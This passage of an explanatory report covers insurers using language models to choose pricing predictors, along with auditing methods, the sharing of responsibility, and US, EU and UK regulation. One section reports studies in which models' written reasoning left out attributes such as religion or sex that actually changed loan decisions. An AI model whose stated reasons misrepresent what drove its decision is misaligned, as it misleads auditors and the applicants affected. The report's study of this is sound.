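In the four-way refit, inferred race may distort some cells more than others. If the language model chose postcode and LASSO chose occupation, the gap in the postcode score could look larger even if the true gaps were equal. The auditor would then attribute an error in the race labels to the language model. Reported race for even a sample of customers would help the auditor detect this. Xin and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold such data and run the tests without giving the insurer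 anyone's race.

Sharma's screen has a related weakness. When group membership is inferred, a group's share appears closer to its average than it is. If members get a probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1, a group that makes up 95% of an area appears to make up 86%. Lowering the threshold can correct for this, but not when the predictor being tested is postcode and membership was inferred from addresses.

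### Whether stated reasons explain a choice

Most language models will explain why they chose a predictor, but the explanation is not a substitute for these tests. The best recent evidence on whether models disclose what influenced them comes from decisions about people. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) changed one attribute at a time in 2,500 artificial loan applications, and in job and university applications, and checked whether seven models' written reasoning cited the attribute when the decision changed. They called an influence unstated if the reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of those cases.

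Five models approved women 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points more often without citing sex. Three models favoured applicants who seemed more proficient in English, by 2.1 to 4.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often and cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed. In its reasoning for one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious obstacle in one version and as acceptable in the other.

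These effects are small, and the unstated biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found for sex and race all favoured women and minorities. Their method is also imperfect, since the language model that checked the reasoning agreed with human judges 84% of the time. But the results show that a model can give a financial reason for a decision that something else changed. Conversely, Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned an applicant's background in its reasoning on loans but called it irrelevant.

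Some evidence suggests that a model's stated reasons can contain real information about how it chooses. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose between options such as flats or loans using random weights for five attributes. The training examples showed the choices but not the weights. When the researchers asked the models for the weights, their answers had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights they actually used. For choices without such training, which are closer to an insurer's case, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.40. Training on accurate reports raised these to about 0.7. However, a correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the actual weights.

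Models seem to answer more general questions about themselves less accurately. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' answers to abstract questions about their own behaviour correlated with their measured behaviour at 0.04 on average, and at −0.11 for discrimination. Asking a model whether it relies on race is therefore close to useless, though asking how much weight it gave to postcode may be slightly informative.

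For models that score applicants directly, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) compares stated reasons with SHAP values, which divide a prediction among its inputs according to how much each one changes it. But SHAP is imperfect too. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found that, on a credit-risk model, SHAP and LIME, another popular method, shared eight of their top ten predictors but ranked them in a different order, and LIME's top predictor was eleventh under SHAP. So if a language model names postcode as its main reason and SHAP ranks it fourth, that alone doesn't prove the explanation false.

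None of these studies tested the explanations models produce for choosing a predictor from a list of names. An auditor can test such an explanation by changing the fact it relies on. Suppose a language model assigns couriers a weight of 0.20, with the explanation that they drive long distances. The auditor can add to the prompt that this insurer's couriers drive no further than its other customers. If the weight then falls close to zero, that supports the explanation. If it stays near 0.20, that suggests either that mileage was not the main reason or that the model did not use the new information. In either case, the explanation would not justify keeping the surcharge.

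## Who is responsible, and what regulators ask for

If an auditor finds that couriers pay a surcharge because of a language model's answer, three organisations may have contributed: the insurer that charges the premium, a vendor that built the pricing software, and the provider that trained the language model. Insurance regulators hold the insurer responsible. Under the August 2026 draft of the questionnaire that twelve US states have been piloting, an insurer's decisions, including those that AI only supports, must comply with all insurance laws (NAIC).

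### What each party can know and change

| | Can usually see | Usually can't see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Claims, premiums, complaints | The vendor's prompts, the language model's training text | Which factors it uses and what it charges |
| Vendor | Prompts, answers, code, fitted weights | The training text, sometimes the final premiums | The prompts, the choice of language model, the list of predictors |
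| Language model provider | Training text, the model's internals, planned updates | Claims, and what a customer does with an answer | The associations themselves, and when to retire a version |

In the courier example, the insurer can see that its couriers cost no more than other drivers, and the vendor can see that the weight of 0.20 came from a prompt. The provider could try to train the association out of the language model, but it has no claims records and probably doesn't know that anyone asked about couriers. Only the insurer can drop the surcharge immediately, so it makes sense to hold the insurer responsible. But if the vendor delivers only a finished formula, the insurer may never learn that a language model contributed to the score, and it can't refit the score without that contribution.

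The language model's provider faces the least legal pressure. Levy (2026) reports in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* that US state lawmakers have retreated from broader bills that would have held developers accountable for bias in AI systems. An insurer mostly has to rely on contracts to get what it wants from a provider.

### The same association at many insurers

Language models from different companies make similar errors when they suggest weights, so insurers that use different models may still import the same association. Many insurers also share a vendor or provider. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best told regulators in August that each insurer may see only its own dependence on a provider, while one weakness could affect many insurers at once (NAIC).

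Shared errors could also be mistaken for evidence. An insurer with only 11 courier claims may base most of its estimate on competitors' published rates. If those competitors got their courier surcharge from a language model, the insurer will charge nearly the same surcharge without consulting one itself. A regulator who compares the filings will see that several companies agree and may find that reassuring.

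Pooling claims would help more than comparing rates. Ten insurers with 11 courier claims each have 110 between them, which raises the credibility weight on actual experience from 10% to 32%. Full weight would take about 98 such insurers. No insurer can pool claims alone, which is a good reason for regulators or the industry's statistical organisations to do it.

### When a model update changes prices

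If an insurer asked a language model for predictors once and then filed a fixed formula, a later update to the model doesn't affect premiums until the insurer rebuilds the score. The risk is greater when the model stays in use after the filing. Suppose the filed rating plan gives a factor for each of five occupation bands, and a language model assigns each new customer's job title to a band. If an update moves couriers from band 3 (factor 1.00) to band 4 (factor 1.15), a $600 premium becomes $690, although no number in the filed plan has changed.

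A regulator could well argue that the assignment of jobs to bands is part of the rate and that the insurer should have filed the change. To avoid the argument, the insurer can have the language model classify all the job titles once, save the result as a table, and file the table. This doesn't work for free text, such as an adjuster's notes, because the insurer can't list every possible note in advance.

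A language model's answers can change without an update from the provider. Imsirovic cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which frontier models did 59% better on simulated cyberattacks when they had ten times the computing budget, with no retraining. The tests did not cover insurance pricing, but a new prompt, a new source of documents or a larger reasoning budget can also alter a model's suggestions. An insurer that approved only the model's name and version would miss these changes.

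### The NAIC bulletin and the pilot

The main US text is a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI, which the NAIC adopted on 4 December 2023. A model bulletin has no force until a state's insurance department issues it, and even then it mostly explains how existing law applies. The NAIC bulletin says each insurer should have a written programme for governing its AI systems, covering risk management, internal controls and third parties. It encourages testing for errors and unfair discrimination but prescribes no test. For outside suppliers, it recommends contract terms on audits and cooperation with regulators, where appropriate and available.

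Twenty-four states had adopted the bulletin by October 2025, according to Hilton's *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers* (2025). The total has probably grown since, because Hilton's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* (2026) described broader adoption by April. The official NAIC list (2026), current to 1 May, gives each state's bulletin and its date. State bulletins can differ from the NAIC model bulletin. Connecticut's, for example, adds an annual certification (Day Pitney, *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin*, 2024).

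The pilot questionnaire is meant to help examiners check what insurers do in practice. California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida and eight other states began using it in March 2026, some in examinations they had already planned and others as a separate inquiry. It has four parts, and a regulator can stop after the first:

- **Exhibit A** counts AI systems and models by business area and asks for an inventory.
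- **Exhibit B** covers governance, including how the insurer tests systems from vendors.
- **Exhibit C** asks about each high-risk model: its version, who developed it, whether the insurer can modify it, how the insurer tested it and when it last did so.
- **Exhibit D** lists 24 kinds of data, such as race, income, education and job history, and asks how models use each one and where it came from.

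In September 2026, Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the pilot's scope was growing. The August draft had already added guidance that treats GLMs as a form of machine learning and warns that they too can discriminate unfairly. This guidance matters when a language model chooses the predictors, because the resulting risk score is often an ordinary GLM. An examiner might never ask about such a score if the questionnaire covered only chatbots and neural networks.

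Even so, the draft has no question about who or what proposed a predictor. An insurer with a courier surcharge would presumably enter "job history" in Exhibit D as internal data. That would be true, but the examiner would learn nothing from it about the language model. The definitions are also ambiguous. Ratemaking counts as having a direct consumer impact, but under the draft this label applies less to systems for "internal analytics", and an insurer could describe a chatbot that suggests predictors as either. Adding a question to Exhibit C about whether a generative model proposed, ranked or weighted any input would fix most of this. The NAIC planned to consider a final version in November 2026, and the wording of that version may differ from the August draft.

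### Vendors, Connecticut and California

The NAIC is also drafting a framework that would apply directly to vendors. Companies that supply data and models to insurers would register with state insurance departments (Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *NAIC Report*, 2025). The latest draft, dated 4 November 2026, covers pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance, which includes car and home cover. It is open for comment until 30 December (NAIC's *Exposure Document Index*).

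It is unclear whether the provider of a general-purpose language model would have to register. The pilot questionnaire defines a third party as any outside organisation that supplies services, data or other resources related to AI, which would include such a provider. According to the summary of changes to NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*, that definition borrows from the registration framework where appropriate. But regulators may not want to register every company whose chatbot an actuary uses. They could achieve most of the same purpose by registering the pricing vendor and requiring it to disclose which language model it used.

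In early December 2026, Connecticut proposed ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims, along with mechanisms to halt unauthorised AI actions (Rodriguez, 2026, *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*). Ongoing testing suits models that are updated, since a single test before launch can't detect later changes. The power to halt a system is more useful against software agents that pay claims or change policies, and would do little about a predictor that a language model suggested a year earlier.

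In November, California's insurance department announced a survey of how insurers use and govern AI and what role vendors play, with answers due on 30 December. A public workshop on 15 December will cover fairness, human oversight and insurers' responsibility for vendors' technology, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026). The department will then decide whether new safeguards or guidance are needed.

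### The EU's high-risk categories

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to their use. Its high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those for detecting fraud. It also includes systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not in car or home insurance. High-risk systems need risk management, checks of the training data for bias, technical documentation, logs and human oversight. Lenders and insurers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a system for one of these credit or insurance purposes.

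These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them, apparently to 2 December 2027. Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including giving technical documentation to companies that build on their models.

The Act divides responsibility more finely than US insurance law does. The "provider" of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, has most of the duties, and the "deployer" that uses it has fewer. But a firm that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use becomes the provider of that system. A life insurer that had a chatbot score applicants would probably take on the provider's full duties, and couldn't pass them back to the chatbot's maker.

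The rules are less clear if the language model only picks predictors for a GLM. The language model doesn't set prices, and the GLM may not count as AI, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some systems based on established methods such as linear and logistic regression. An insurer could argue that neither part of the process is high-risk, although together they determine what a customer pays. That argument would be weaker under the NAIC draft, which counts GLMs as machine learning.

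EIOPA's opinion of August 2025 covers insurance systems that the Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk, including most car and home pricing. It is addressed to national supervisors and creates no new duties. It explains how existing insurance law applies to AI, in proportion to the risk, and confirms that insurers remain responsible for systems they buy. EIOPA also expects insurers to keep records of data and modelling methods so that someone else can reproduce the results. The prompt and answer used to elicit a prior would fit naturally into these records, since nobody could reproduce the prior without them.

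### The UK review

In July 2026, a review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, recommended that it consider whether to extend its rules to language models. Sheldon Mills, the FCA executive who led the review, suggested doing so within three to six months. Seers (2026), in *Financial Services' AI Dangers Highlighted by Regulator's Review*, reports that the FCA isn't bound by the recommendation.

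Mills was mainly concerned about people who ask chatbots for financial advice. More than a quarter of UK consumers trust them for this, and few realise that the protections for regulated advice don't apply. The review also warned about firms' reliance on a handful of technology providers, which is closer to the problem of shared errors in risk scores. If the FCA regulated language models, it could ask a provider directly about changes between versions, which an individual insurer has little power to do.

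### Five internal controls

None of these texts prescribes a procedure for handling predictors chosen by a language model. An insurer could build one from five controls, which are much more useful together than separately.

The first is a record of where each predictor came from. For the courier surcharge, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed by | Language model, with exact version and date |
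| Prompt and full answer | Saved |
| Courier weight from data alone | 0.00, give or take 0.30 |
| Courier weight with elicited prior | 0.18 |
| Claims behind the estimate | 11 |
| Decision | Rejected by a named actuary; couriers pay the average rate |

The record takes almost no effort to make at the time, but it may be impossible to reconstruct later, particularly once the provider has retired that version of the model.

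The next control is a comparison score fitted to the insurer's data alone, as in the four-way refit. It is the most valuable of the five controls and needs no new data or access to the language model.

Having a named actuary approve the predictors makes that person responsible for the decision, but it is a weak control on its own. Someone who has to approve 40 plausible predictors in an afternoon will probably approve them all. Showing the actuary the data-only weights as well provides a basis for questioning the predictors. Imsirovic suggested that regulators ask for an example in which a person challenged, changed or stopped a result, which would be difficult for a company with hundreds of approvals and no rejections to provide.

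To retest a model after a change, an insurer needs a fixed set of questions and an estimate of how much the answers normally vary. Suppose the old version, asked 20 times, gave couriers an average weight of 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.04, and the new version, also asked 20 times, gives 0.26 with the same standard deviation. Each average has a standard error of about 0.009, so the difference of 0.06 is almost five times its standard error of 0.013. The change is real, and the insurer should look at it before the new version affects any price. If both versions give 0.20, the insurer has learned only that the answer is stable, and it may still be wrong.

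The insurer should decide in advance what triggers a retest, and include changes to the prompt and the documents supplied with it.

The last control is access. An insurer needs the right to test a vendor's system, advance notice of updates, a way to stay on the old version while it tests the new one, and copies of the prompts and answers. Imsirovic warned that testing rights and notice of updates can be much harder to obtain than internal controls. A small insurer has little chance of negotiating special terms with OpenAI or Google, but it rarely needs them because it can put the same questions to the public model itself. Its effort is better spent on the contract with the vendor, which has information the insurer can't get any other way.

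### What insurers object to

Hilton reports in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* that trade groups heavily criticised the pilot before it began. In December 2025 the American Council of Life Insurers, in *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0*, called for voluntary participation, stronger confidentiality and an end to duplicate requests from different states. It also asked regulators to delete Exhibit D, which it considered an overly burdensome manual process, and to take no punitive measures against participating companies during the pilot.

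The complaint about duplication is fair. Each state can change the questions, so an insurer that operates in all twelve states could in principle get twelve versions of the questionnaire. The August draft partly addresses this by letting an insurer point to information it has already given any state, which regulators "may accept". The life insurers had asked that regulators be required to accept any information from the past 12 months unless they had a specific reason not to. That seems reasonable for governance documents, but less so for information about a language model that has since changed.

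Their proposal on scope is harder to defend. They wanted Exhibit A to leave out algorithms that don't make autonomous decisions. That would have excluded a language model that only suggests predictors to an actuary, however much its suggestions affected prices. Regulators instead included GLMs in the exhibit's scope.

The five controls cost much less than filling in Exhibit D for hundreds of models, and the insurer can limit them to scores that a language model helped to build. A small firm may still find the controls a burden, but it can choose its predictors without a language model.

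Vendors whose product is a set of carefully tuned prompts have reason to worry about trade secrets. Regulators promise to keep pilot answers confidential, to the extent that state law allows. An insurer that simply asked a chatbot to rank 40 predictors has few secrets to protect, because models answer so similarly that a competitor could ask the same question and get nearly the same list.

### What consumers could object to

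Consumers could fairly object that the pilot does too little for them. It gives policyholders no new rights, and a courier who suspects that a surcharge is unjustified can't use the pilot to check.

Insurers also do most of the testing themselves. Under the August draft, the insurer sets the criteria for a high-risk model, which largely determines which models the examiner sees in detail. It may also choose its own threshold for what is financially material. Regulators can ask for the full inventory and the reasoning behind the risk ratings, and can set the threshold themselves. These safeguards work only if the examiner has the time and skill to challenge an insurer's classification. The inventory also does not include a chatbot that the insurer regards as an office tool.

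The NAIC promised in August to give public updates throughout the pilot, though insurers' answers will stay confidential. Insurers will probably be more candid if competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers can't read their individual answers. That reason for confidentiality doesn't apply to totals, which regulators could publish without revealing any insurer's formula. They could report how many insurers use language models to choose or weight predictors, how many compared the result with a data-only score, and how large the differences were.
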